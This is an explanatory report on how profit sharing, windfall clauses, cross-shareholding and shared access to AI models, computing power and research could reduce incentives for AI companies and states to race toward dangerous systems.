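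*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) explains the fear of falling behind without assuming that states care about relative position for its own sake. In Powell's model, states want only absolute gains, but one that gets ahead may later use force against the other. If the state that is ahead would gain more from fighting than it would lose, the other cannot accept a deal that leaves it behind, however much the deal enriches it. Otherwise, the gap is harmless and the states can cooperate.

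Powell's explanation seems the most useful for AI because it identifies something governments can change. Today, nuclear weapons make attacking a major power extremely dangerous for the attacker. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, would remove that protection. Shulman expects AI to start threatening nuclear deterrence around the time it can automate its own improvement. Measures that keep a lead from being usable as a weapon, such as secure nuclear forces and strong cyber defences, could therefore make a share of the wealth more acceptable. Drexler hoped purely defensive military systems could have a similar effect by letting rivals protect themselves without threatening each other.

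### Companies, founders and states

A company owned by outside investors probably comes closest to valuing gains linearly. Its shareholders can spread their money across many firms, so they can tolerate a gamble that may ruin one firm. A board acting for them would value a 50 percent chance of $10 trillion at about $5 trillion, and would not accept a small certain share just because the possible winnings were enormous. Such a board would share mainly to avoid the cost of the race and the danger of catastrophe.

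An investor with equal stakes in two competing AI companies has little reason to care which one wins, and Bostrom recommended cross-investment between competitors for much the same reason. But an employee whose savings are mostly in one company's shares stands to lose nearly everything if a rival wins, and would probably give up a good deal of the possible gain to reduce that risk.

It is harder to tell whether founders would value a share of the gains as much as winning. They already have more money than they could spend on themselves, which suggests that a further hundredfold gain would matter little to them. Bostrom gave several reasons why it might matter. Some people want to be the richest, and only one person can be, however much the economy grows. Future wealth might also buy things that are not for sale today, such as a much longer life or greater mental capacity, in which case a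 billionaire could live a thousand times as long as a millionaire.

Ideals, like greed, could lead a founder to refuse a share of the gains. Bostrom pointed out that a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy lives has linear utility, because a billion galaxies can support a billion times as many lives as one. Such a founder might refuse a share that would satisfy a selfish person, and so might one who believes that only their own company can be trusted with the technology. Bostrom and colleagues thought that typical individuals get diminishing returns from power too, and would much rather control their own lives for certain than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's. But founders of AI companies may not be typical in this respect.

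For states, the wealth argument works best where security is not at stake. A government that wants better hospitals and higher pensions can get most of what it wants from a modest share of a very large total. But governments at the frontier have shown that they also care about their lead. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow a rival, even though its own companies would lose income. A desire for wealth alone doesn't easily explain this decision, which fits both Powell's account and Grieco's. A frontier state would probably accept money to make up for lost income, but not for lost control.

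### What the frontier adds to held models

The equal split between A and B makes restraint look better than it is, because it assumes they divide the 100 units that the most advanced AI would produce. Under a restraint agreement, they could divide only what held models produce. If held models produce 80 units, each developer gets 40, and with logarithmic utility the threshold for racing falls from 85 to 80 percent. If they produce 50, it falls to 70 percent. If they produce only 20, it falls to 50 percent, no higher than for a developer with linear utility who could share all 100 units.

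A restraint agreement therefore looks much better if models held at the agreed limit already provide most of what people want. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they could, if the limit were high enough. The scenario he discusses lets AI improve to about the level of top human geniuses before a long pause, and its writers expect the economy to grow at double- or even triple-digit yearly rates. Alexander thought the surplus would be big enough to satisfy even people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. These forecasts are about models far stronger than today's, so they support a high limit much better than an immediate freeze.

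Some benefits may require AI more capable than any safe ceiling would allow. Bostrom and colleagues observed that superintelligence might free people from ageing, and that anyone who cared greatly about their own survival, or their family's, would want it to arrive in time. A ten-year delay could deprive an old or seriously ill person of everything the technology had to offer, while a younger person might only have to wait. How much people would gain from going beyond the ceiling therefore varies, and using models held at the ceiling to speed up medical research might be a more persuasive payment than cash.

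One more step in AI capability can be worth far more for strategic control than all the steps before it. If two countries have the same held model, neither can use it to dominate the other, but a slightly stronger system might find weaknesses in a rival's defences that the held model misses. A government can therefore be satisfied with its income under a pause and still be strongly tempted to break the agreement.

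The calculations for held models also assume a developer that breaks out and fails is left with 1 unit. If it kept its income from held models, it would lose nothing by trying. Frontier companies already own their held models, so the threat has to be the loss of something else, such as customers, licences or chip supply.

Even if nobody breaks out, a pause can shift the balance of power, because countries with equally capable models can still grow at different rates. One may have more electricity, more factories or fewer rules against building. Alexander imagined an American economy growing by 150 percent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 percent. If they started out equal, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years. At ordinary growth rates of 3 and 2 percent, it would be only 10 percent larger. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview on the economy warns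 that countries that delay joining an AI boom might see their rivals grow to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times their size.

In Alexander's example, the Chinese economy has grown about a thousandfold in the same ten years. The agreement has made China vastly richer, but its relative power has shrunk, from 50 percent of the combined economy to under 10. Chinese leaders who saw this coming might abandon the agreement in its first few years, while they could still compete, even though the Americans had kept every promise about AI capability.

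The scenario's solution is to confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. A side payment could in principle also keep the countries equal. The faster-growing country would have to hand over a tenth of its economy each year, in productive assets and not just consumer goods, and both economies would then grow by 125 percent a year. A government that wanted only wealth could easily afford this, but one that wanted to stay ahead would lose its lead by paying.

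## Windfall clauses and profit sharing between companies

AI companies can promise to share their profits before anyone knows which of them will succeed. Bostrom had outlined this idea, and *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a detailed proposal. A company that signed would have to give part of its profits to good causes if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The money was meant to help people who had lost their jobs to AI and to spread gains that might otherwise go to a few shareholders.

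The windfall clause was not meant to slow the race. In a 2019 talk about the project, O'Keefe mentioned only in passing that sharing might signal to countries that they would gain more from cooperating than from racing. Later researchers took that idea much further, because the gap between winning and losing drives a race, and a promise to share can narrow it.

### The trigger and the rates

O’Keefe and colleagues suggested counting annual profits as a windfall once they reach about 1 percent of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. They preferred a share of output to a sum in dollars because AI might make the economy far larger, and a profit that looks absurd today could then be ordinary. The rates work like income tax brackets, each applying only to the profits that fall within it. These were the illustrative figures:

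| Annual profits as a share of world output | Rate owed on profits within the bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2 percent of world output would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent of the rest, or about a tenth of its profits in total. Under a forecast of world output that does not account for advanced AI, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion. No company seems to have ever reached the 20 percent bracket. Apple earned about 0.06 percent of world output in 2018 and would have owed nothing. The small payments in the 1 percent bracket would get a company used to paying and make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

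Company directors have a duty to their shareholders, so it is unclear whether they may sign away hundreds of billions of dollars. O’Keefe and colleagues looked mainly at the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Judges there seldom overrule directors' business decisions, and they allow companies to make donations of reasonable size that could plausibly help the company, such as by earning goodwill or attracting staff. O’Keefe said in his talk that courts had upheld corporate giving in all seven cases in which shareholders had challenged it.

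O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge a windfall clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. A gift of $488 billion would hardly look reasonable on the day of payment. But if a company had a 1 percent chance of owing that sum every year from 2060, and discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, the promise would cost it about $650 million in today's terms. That is around 60 percent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

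This argument weakens as AI improves. If the chance of a windfall were 20 percent, the same promise would cost about $13 billion, and more if the payments might start sooner. A company that expects a windfall also has less reason to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues thought the proposal urgent. By now, directors might need more than goodwill to justify signing, such as the same promise from their rivals, which could be worth much more to them.

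One of the clause's design goals also conflicts with restraint. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to remain competitive and always be better off earning more, and they argued that the clause would hardly reduce the incentive to innovate because it applied only to very unlikely profits. That is a strength in a scheme about fairness, but it also means the clause would do little to reduce the temptation to abandon restraint.

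### How a pledge could slow a race

The link between sharing and safety comes from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster.

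A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. By staying behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

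s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety to at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25, so the race has a 75 percent chance of ending in disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff is only 0.05 whether it follows or overtakes.

Lower enmity makes the race safer. If two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each knows the other's capability, the average risk of disaster falls from 67 percent at an enmity of 1 to 42 percent at an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects.

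A windfall clause is another way to do it, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) showed in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their version, the winner gives a share t of the prize to good causes. The companies have a donation enmity, w, towards those causes. At w = 0, a donated dollar is worth as much to a company as one it keeps, and at w = 1 it is worth nothing. The expected payoffs become

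- winner: (1 − tw) × s
- loser: [(1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − w)] × s

This affects the companies' choices in the same way as multiplying enmity by (1 − t)/(1 − tw). The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and donation enmity of 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
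| 10% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the winner gives away nearly four-fifths of the prize but is still more than three times better off than with no clause, because it no longer faces a 75 percent chance of getting nothing.

The illustrative rates from O'Keefe and colleagues are far below 79 percent. A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would owe about 10 percent of them, which reduces the risk of disaster only from 75 to 73 percent. Even a company with profits equal to all of world output would owe just 47 percent. The pledge can be smaller when the lead is larger. If the leader were ahead by 0.6, its safety would already be 0.75, and a pledge of 29 percent would raise it to 1. Under the illustrative brackets, a company would owe 29 percent only once its profits reached about 15.5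 percent of world output.

The choice of w matters as much as the rates. A donation enmity of w = 0.2 means that a company values money given to charity at 80 cents on the dollar, whether it won or lost. Some founders may feel that way, but a board acting for outside investors probably does not. At w = 0.6, pledging half the prize raises the winner's safety to 0.35 instead of 0.45. At w = 1, the pledge has no effect because it shrinks the winner's and loser's payoffs in the same proportion. So a windfall clause slows this race only if the companies care about what the money will do. They would therefore have a reason to agree on causes that all of them value.

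### Which companies would sign

Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by signing, especially in dangerous races. They first considered an early clause, which companies negotiate before anyone knows who is ahead. With two companies, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, both would pledge the entire prize if their donation enmity was no higher than about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to 0.67, so they would sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's victory. They would do so because the race without a clause is so dangerous that few of them expect to get anything from it.

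Companies that agree to a clause late already know one another's capabilities. If the winner's safety without a clause would be s, both sides gain from a suitable clause whenever w is below 1/(1 + s). In the example with a lead of 0.2, that limit is 0.8. The leader would prefer the smallest pledge that guarantees full safety, 79 percent, which gives it a payoff of 0.84. If it had pledged the whole prize early, it would get 0.80, so it might ask to renegotiate, but it would not want to drop the clause altogether, because its payoff would then be 0.25.

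Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can thus make a race more dangerous, but the added danger usually gives companies more reason to accept a windfall clause. In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. Inspectors who verify a restraint agreement may reveal this information.

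A company whose lead is at least as great as the enmity is an exception. It can be completely safe without a clause, and signing would only cost it money. This strengthens the case for agreeing on shares before any company has a clear lead.

Companies may fail to adopt a windfall clause even if they would all prefer having one. If company B signs and company A does not, A shares in the benefits if B wins but keeps all its own winnings if it wins itself, so each company has a reason to wait for the other to sign. Bova and colleagues proposed an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. A company that refuses can then no longer profit from its rivals' promises, because its refusal cancels the clause for everyone.

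The drawback of this solution is that it gives every competitor a veto. The contract would have to include Chinese companies as well as American ones, and make some provision for companies that do not exist yet. If signatories start without the others, they may be at a disadvantage in raising money, because investors could prefer a company that keeps all its profits. In response to this objection, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that signatories might pay in shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on the profits. That would protect fundraising, but those investors would still have reasons to want their company to win.

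A company might also sign the clause and later refuse to pay. In the example, a winner that refuses to pay after reaching safety keeps 1 instead of 0.84, and by then it may be too powerful for a court to compel.

### Paying the rival instead of a charity

A promise to share a prize can narrow the gap between winner and loser more efficiently if the money goes to the loser rather than to charity. If the winner of a prize of 100 gives 40 to charity, it ends up 60 ahead of the loser, compared with 20 ahead if it gives the 40 to the loser.

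Tan examined this kind of sharing in December 2025 with a real-options model, a way of valuing the chance to wait before making an irreversible investment. Two developers each decide when to deploy a powerful AI. Deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. The first to deploy gets the prize, V, except for a share S that goes to the other. A catastrophe harms both equally, whoever caused it. Leading becomes better than following once the prize exceeds

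I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose that deployment costs 1, a catastrophe would cost each of two developers 10, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything, both want to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 1.25. At that value, a developer expects to lose 2 whether it deploys or lets the other go first. A planner who added up both developers' gains and losses would wait until the prize was worth 6.25.

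The developers' threshold rises to only 1.56 if the follower receives 10 percent of the prize, and to 2.5 if it receives 25 percent. At 40 percent, the threshold reaches the planner's 6.25. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to make either developer deploy first out of fear that the other will, because the first to deploy bears the cost and receives no more than its rival. The share needed to match the planner's choice grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, but never quite reaches half.

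Tan offered the 2020 windfall clause as a way to achieve such a split. However, that clause pays charities, and in these equations a developer that values only its own income has much less reason to wait if the winner pays a charity than if it pays its rival. If the winner gave half the prize to charity, the threshold would be 2.5, the same as if it gave a quarter to its rival.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies instead of the two countries in the earlier game. The companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. If they race, they use half, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would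 use 0.06 percent, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent risk.

The difference arises because a company that speeds up ignores the extra danger to the other two and improves its own chance of winning a prize worth half the industry's final value. The companies split the other half equally, whoever wins. A company with a one-year head start has two and a half times a rival's odds of winning.

The contest between companies and their disregard for the danger to others multiply each other's effect on risk, so the share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on which is removed first. If the prize no longer depends on speed but companies still ignore the danger to others, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the risk under the common rule. If companies first start counting all the danger their own research creates, the risk falls to 33 percent,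 and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. With a risk of 25 percent at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, an average of 44. The prize still plays a large role, but a smaller one than in the main case.

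The formula for the companies' choices shows what profit sharing could do. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish helps to win, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, this comes to 8.3 percent a month, and the contest accounts for 7.5 of it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough.

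If the companies agree to pool half the prize and divide it equally, π falls from 50 to 25 percent. If they pool all of it, π falls to zero and they no longer have a prize to compete for.

| Arrangement | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race with no sharing | 18 months | 75% |
| Race with half the prize pooled | 29 months | 49% |
| Race with the whole prize pooled | 55 months | 12% |
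| Common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

Profit sharing might therefore achieve much of what a common rule would, without anyone measuring how each company uses its chips. Auditors would instead have to measure profits, which companies already report. But the companies in the table are still racing, and none has agreed to stop at a held model.

If the winner gave half the prize to charity, π would fall only to 33 percent. A levy that took the same fraction of profits from every company, winner or loser, would leave π at 50 percent. Steeply rising brackets would work better than a flat rate because they take the most from the company that pulls ahead.

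Paying only one company for restraint would achieve much less. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the others would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. Other measures do not affect the contest. The White House Accord, for example, leaves each company free to choose its speed. In Gan's model, immediate publication of every capability finding would remove both forces.

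### What companies have promised

None of the AI companies' best-known commitments pays companies that lose the race. OpenAI's former profit cap came closest in form to a windfall clause. When OpenAI became a "capped-profit" company in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times the money they had put in, and profits above the limit would go to the nonprofit that governed the company. An investor who had put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, so most of the financial reward for winning remained. But profit above the cap was worth nothing to that investor, which could have weakened the pressure to take risks for an even larger win.

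OpenAI's cap on investors' returns could reassure a rival only to the extent that the rival trusted OpenAI's nonprofit, which would have controlled both the excess money and the AI. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A limit gives a rival little reason to slow down if the company can renegotiate it as large profits become more likely.

OpenAI's 2018 charter made a promise much closer to restraint than profit sharing is. OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts back on safety only to stay ahead of the runner-up, so in a race between two teams, the runner-up's withdrawal would let the leader be completely safe.

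But the charter offered OpenAI nothing in return for standing aside. OpenAI still had as much to gain from winning instead of losing, and the same incentive to decide that a rival was not close enough, or not careful enough, for the promise to apply. If the likely leaders had made a matching commitment to give a set share of their profits to any company that stood aside, OpenAI would have had some financial reason to keep its promise.

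In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out ideas for sharing the gains from AI with the public. They included a public wealth fund, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), and dividends paid directly to citizens. AI companies would partly finance the fund, which would invest in AI companies and other businesses on behalf of Americans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposals a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects to develop such ideas.

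Such a fund could make many people richer, but it would do little to slow OpenAI or its competitors. It would pay dividends to citizens whichever company won, and nothing to the companies that lost. It would also not reassure the Chinese government, since the payments would go to Americans. The fund might affect the race through its votes if it held large voting stakes in all the leading companies, since it would be an owner indifferent to which of them won.

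Fortune reported in October 2026, from Anthropic's filing to go public, that each of the company's seven founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledge takes the same proportion of a founder's equity whether Anthropic wins or comes second. If the founders care about the causes they support, winning is still worth nearly its full value to them, because a larger fortune means larger gifts.

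Rivals might mind an Anthropic victory slightly less if they liked those causes, but the pledges cover only the founders' own shares. The founders can also give away that equity without losing their joint majority of the votes on most company matters, so the pledges change very little for a competitor who fears living under someone else's AI more than being poorer than a rival. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that the 2020 windfall clause has the same limitation, because it distributes the profits of advanced AI but not the power to decide how that AI is used.

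### Shares in a competitor

Companies could also share the prize by owning part of each other, as Bostrom recommended. Suppose companies A and B each own a fraction h of the other's shares, and the winner's business ends up worth 100 while the loser's is worth nothing. Each company indirectly owns part of itself through its stake in the other, so A's outside shareholders get 100/(1 + h) if A wins and 100h/(1 + h) if B wins. With h at 25 percent, they get 80 if A wins and 20 if B wins. In Tan's example, where the follower needed 40 percent of the prize, each company would need to own two-thirds of the other, which is close to a merger.

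This has a practical advantage over a windfall clause, because the loser already holds its claim when the race ends and does not have to wait for the winner to donate. It would also receive part of the benefit before then if share prices rose. But the stakes would be very expensive. At the valuations the companies were seeking in 2026, above $2 trillion for Anthropic and about $1.4 trillion for OpenAI, a quarter of Anthropic would be worth roughly $500 billion and a quarter of OpenAI roughly $350 billion. The two could swap new shares and settle the difference, which would take far less cash than buying the stakes on the market.

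Takeover defences and competition law are harder problems. O'Keefe and colleagues, who considered a fund that would buy shares in AI companies for the public, noted that boards often use "poison pills", which dilute an unwelcome buyer's stake, to stop anyone acquiring more than 10 or 15 percent. They also warned that a fund with large, actively managed stakes in several competing AI companies could attract antitrust scrutiny. Direct holdings between competitors seem likely to attract more scrutiny. Non-voting shares would reduce the concern that one company was steering the other but still narrow the financial gap between them.

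Sharing profits between AI companies weakens every kind of competition between them at once. If company A receives 40 percent of company B's profits, A has less reason to race B to a dangerous system, but also less reason to undercut B's prices or build a better product for customers. Gan argued for treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but did not claim that an exemption for AI companies would be harmless. Under American guidance, some joint ventures and standard-setting are already judged by weighing their benefits against their harms, but a general pool of profits looks much more like the agreements that competition law exists to prevent.

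Charitable promises raise fewer legal problems than promises to pay rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the US Federal Trade Commission's view that companies can work together on social responsibility without harming competition. But charitable promises also do less to slow a race. A possible compromise is to pay rivals only out of profits above the windfall threshold of 1 percent of world output, about 17 times Apple's share in 2018. Companies would compete for customers as they do now until one of them passed that threshold, after which most of its further gains would go to the companies that had lost.

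## Sharing access to held models, computing power and research

A leader can begin sharing finished models, chips and research results on the day an agreement starts because they already exist, whereas a share of its future profits is worth nothing until it earns them. Sharing can also cost the giver much less than it is worth to the recipient, unlike cash, which is worth about the same to both. A leader that lets another country use a held model pays only for the chips and electricity that run it, while the recipient may gain better medicine or safer software.

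That difference can sustain an agreement when cash cannot. By month 24 of Gan's game between two countries, cash paid in instalments cannot sustain the agreement, because a leader that pays more will fund fewer inspectors. Access also comes in instalments, since the follower enjoys it until it is caught cheating. But if the leader loses only a tenth of what the follower gains from access, the leader stays willing to fund the inspectors, and the agreement holds once the access is worth about 0.43 units, roughly a tenth of the value of full control. If the leader loses half of what the follower gains, no amount of access is enough. Both results assume that a follower caught cheating has gained little from the access by then.

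### Use of a model without its weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A provider that offers its model through an API keeps the weights to itself, but the recipient can still use the model to diagnose patients, write software or search a power grid's code for flaws. But the recipient has no control over the model and no assurance that the provider will continue the service.

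Access can be withdrawn very quickly. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing both models for every customer. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company could not enforce it selectively on a shared cloud service.

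A restraint agreement would need a more precise way to withdraw access. If the only way to punish one violator is to cut off hundreds of millions of users, the violator may reasonably doubt that the provider will do it. Separate services for each party would make the threat more believable. Even then, withdrawal ends only future benefits, and a recipient keeps the medicines it has designed and the software it has repaired.

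The recipient might also use the model for AI research. In Gan's equations, a more capable model speeds up research. A follower six months behind would work about 14 percent faster with the leader's model than with its own, but this advantage shrinks as it catches up. It would draw level with the halted leader in 11.8 months instead of 12. At month 24, that gain raises the required value of access from 0.43 to 0.52. The estimate leaves out copying, in which a follower collects the model's answers and trains its own model on them. Providers can limit requests and look for suspicious patterns, but a government that controls many ordinary-looking accounts would be hard to stop.

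### Computing power

Computing power gives a recipient more independence. The recipient can run models that others built, train small ones in its own languages and keep its patients' records within its borders. But inspectors may need to look inside the data centre to tell whether the recipient is also training a stronger model there.

By Gan's figures, the danger is large. A follower six months behind, if given the leader's computing power, would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two countries would fund even on the first day. The 4.4-month estimate is calculated as if the follower no longer learned anything from the leader. If ideas kept spreading at their usual rate, the same equations would give less than four months.

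Few leaders would give away so much hardware, but smaller gifts matter too. Computing power doubles every six months during Gan's pause, so doubling the follower's supply at the start shortens its catch-up time as much as six months of waiting would. Quadrupling it has the same effect as a year of waiting, and moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 6.9.

The giver can take computing power back more easily if the chips are in its own data centres. It can end a rental there as quickly as it can end access to a model, and it has some chance of noticing a large training run. Exported chips keep working after a violation, and refusing to send more is a slow punishment. If the world's computing power doubles every nine months, a country cut off from new chips still has about 64 percent of its former share after 5.74 months, the time a follower needs to catch up from month 24. Rented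 computing is therefore the safer side payment, though a recipient that wants independence will value it less.

### Research findings

Once the leader has shared a better way to train models with the follower's engineers, it cannot take that knowledge back and can only withhold later findings. During a pause, the engineers could use the method to make held models cheaper but would have to refrain from building stronger ones. Knowing the method would also leave them better prepared for a breakout.

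Gan assumes that ideas spreading from the leader close 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. Halving that rate would add 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while doubling it, as a deliberate sharing programme might, would cut about 3.1 months. The table compares this with the other transfers. The two countries will fund at most 0.056 findings a month.

| What the follower receives at the start | Months to catch the halted leader | Monitoring needed on the first day (findings a month) | Last workable date |
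|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.0 | 0.032 | Month 18.9 |
| Use of the leader's model for research | 11.8 | 0.032 | About month 18 |
| Ideas from the leader at twice the rate | 8.9 | 0.043 | About month 11 |
| Four times its own computing power | 8.6 | 0.044 | Month 6.9 |
| The leader's computing power | 4.4 | 0.087 | Never |

If the leading country shared everything it knew, the countries would be equally capable, and any country that secretly made an advance would immediately take the lead. The agreement could then survive only if a small lead were not decisive. For two countries that also have equal computing power, Gan finds that cooperation could last until month 22.8 if a decisive lead requires 18 months' worth of full-speed progress, but only until month 5.7 if it requires nine months' worth. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation cannot begin.

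Findings about safety are much less dangerous to share. In Gan's equations, they reduce the risk of catastrophe without helping the follower catch up, and the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Sharing the leader's safety findings would bring the follower closer to the leader's rate with little sacrifice by the leader, and matching the two rates extends Gan's agreement to month 25.5. In practice, safety findings are hard to separate from findings that help the follower catch up, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

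### Trading discoveries for a rival's withdrawal

There is nevertheless a case for sharing some capability research with a rival. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain in which a laggard stops pursuing one powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They named it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to use nuclear energy.

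In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in basic AI. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery earns money for any state that has it, and earns the leader more if the laggard lacks it. Each new discovery at the frontier also has a fixed chance of leading to transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

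Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the laggard stays the same number of discoveries behind. The leader does not share the discovery that completes transformative AI. If the leader withholds anything else, or the laggard resumes research, the two return to racing permanently.

The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard determines whether both accept the bargain. In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides accept. When it is three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep the income from its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

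The effect occurs when basic AI is valuable enough for the laggard to keep researching however far behind it falls. If basic AI is less valuable, a large enough gap always prevents a race. A distant laggard may drop out without a deal, or the leader may share to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If basic AI is too valuable, at least one side prefers racing whatever the size of the gap.

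Stafford and Trager's sufficient conditions for the Goldilocks effect also include frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one discovery leads to transformative AI, and high stakes in winning. High stakes help because a leader with little to fear from losing has little reason to share with its rival. When Stafford and Trager made losing a quarter as bad as in the example, the laggard became willing to stand aside and the leader became unwilling to share, however large or small the gap between them.

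In this model, sharing technology can work where cash fails. If the leader pays the laggard cash to stop researching, its lead grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before then. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying earlier still, and so on, until neither has a reason to make the deal at all. Sharing discoveries prevents this by keeping the gap constant. Its advantage over cash is greatest when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away, though there are other cases where cash works and sharing technology does not.

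Stafford and Trager found that some bargains hold even if the laggard can do research in secret, especially when transformative AI is distant or accidents are likely or costly. An accident would expose the secret programme, and an honest laggard gets the leader's older discoveries without paying for research. Stafford and Trager also studied bargains in which the leader's discoveries are secret and it promises to hand one over at regular intervals. If bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the bargain can collapse, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is cheating.

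However, the bargain restrains only the laggard, which agrees to let the leader reach transformative AI first. Given the risks in Gan's game, this is safer than a race but more dangerous than a mutual pause.

A mutual pause also changes which side payment works best. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard's ability to resume the race deters the leader from breaking the agreement, but in Gan's it gives the follower a reason to cheat. During a pause, the leader's lead does not grow, so the follower remains a threat without new discoveries, and becomes a greater one each month as it gains chips. This greatly weakens the main argument for sharing technology instead of cash or access. Stafford and Trager mention API access to an AI model only in a footnote, as another way to compensate a laggard, but it seems better suited to a pause than sharing discoveries, which their model focuses on.

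### Publishing everything

Companies could also publish all their research immediately. In Gan's model of three racing companies, this slows them to the pace they would choose under a common rule. A company that does more research then moves its rivals forward as far as itself, so it gets no better chance of winning the prize. It also brings the benefits and dangers of stronger AI forward for all three in the same proportion, so it has no private reason to go faster than the group would want. Merely removing the prize for speed would leave each company using 0.33 percent of its computing power on capability research, while publication reduces the average to 0.06 percent.

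In practice, publication would fall short of this. A company that waited three months to publish would keep a three-month head start, which improves its odds against a rival by about 25 percent in Gan's calibration. Keeping some research private would also restore some of the incentive to race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals here, but they could read the same publications. In his two-country model, this flow of ideas speeds up the follower, so a government could ease the race among its own companies while weakening an agreement with another state. Limiting publication to domestic companies would avoid this only if the findings did not leak.

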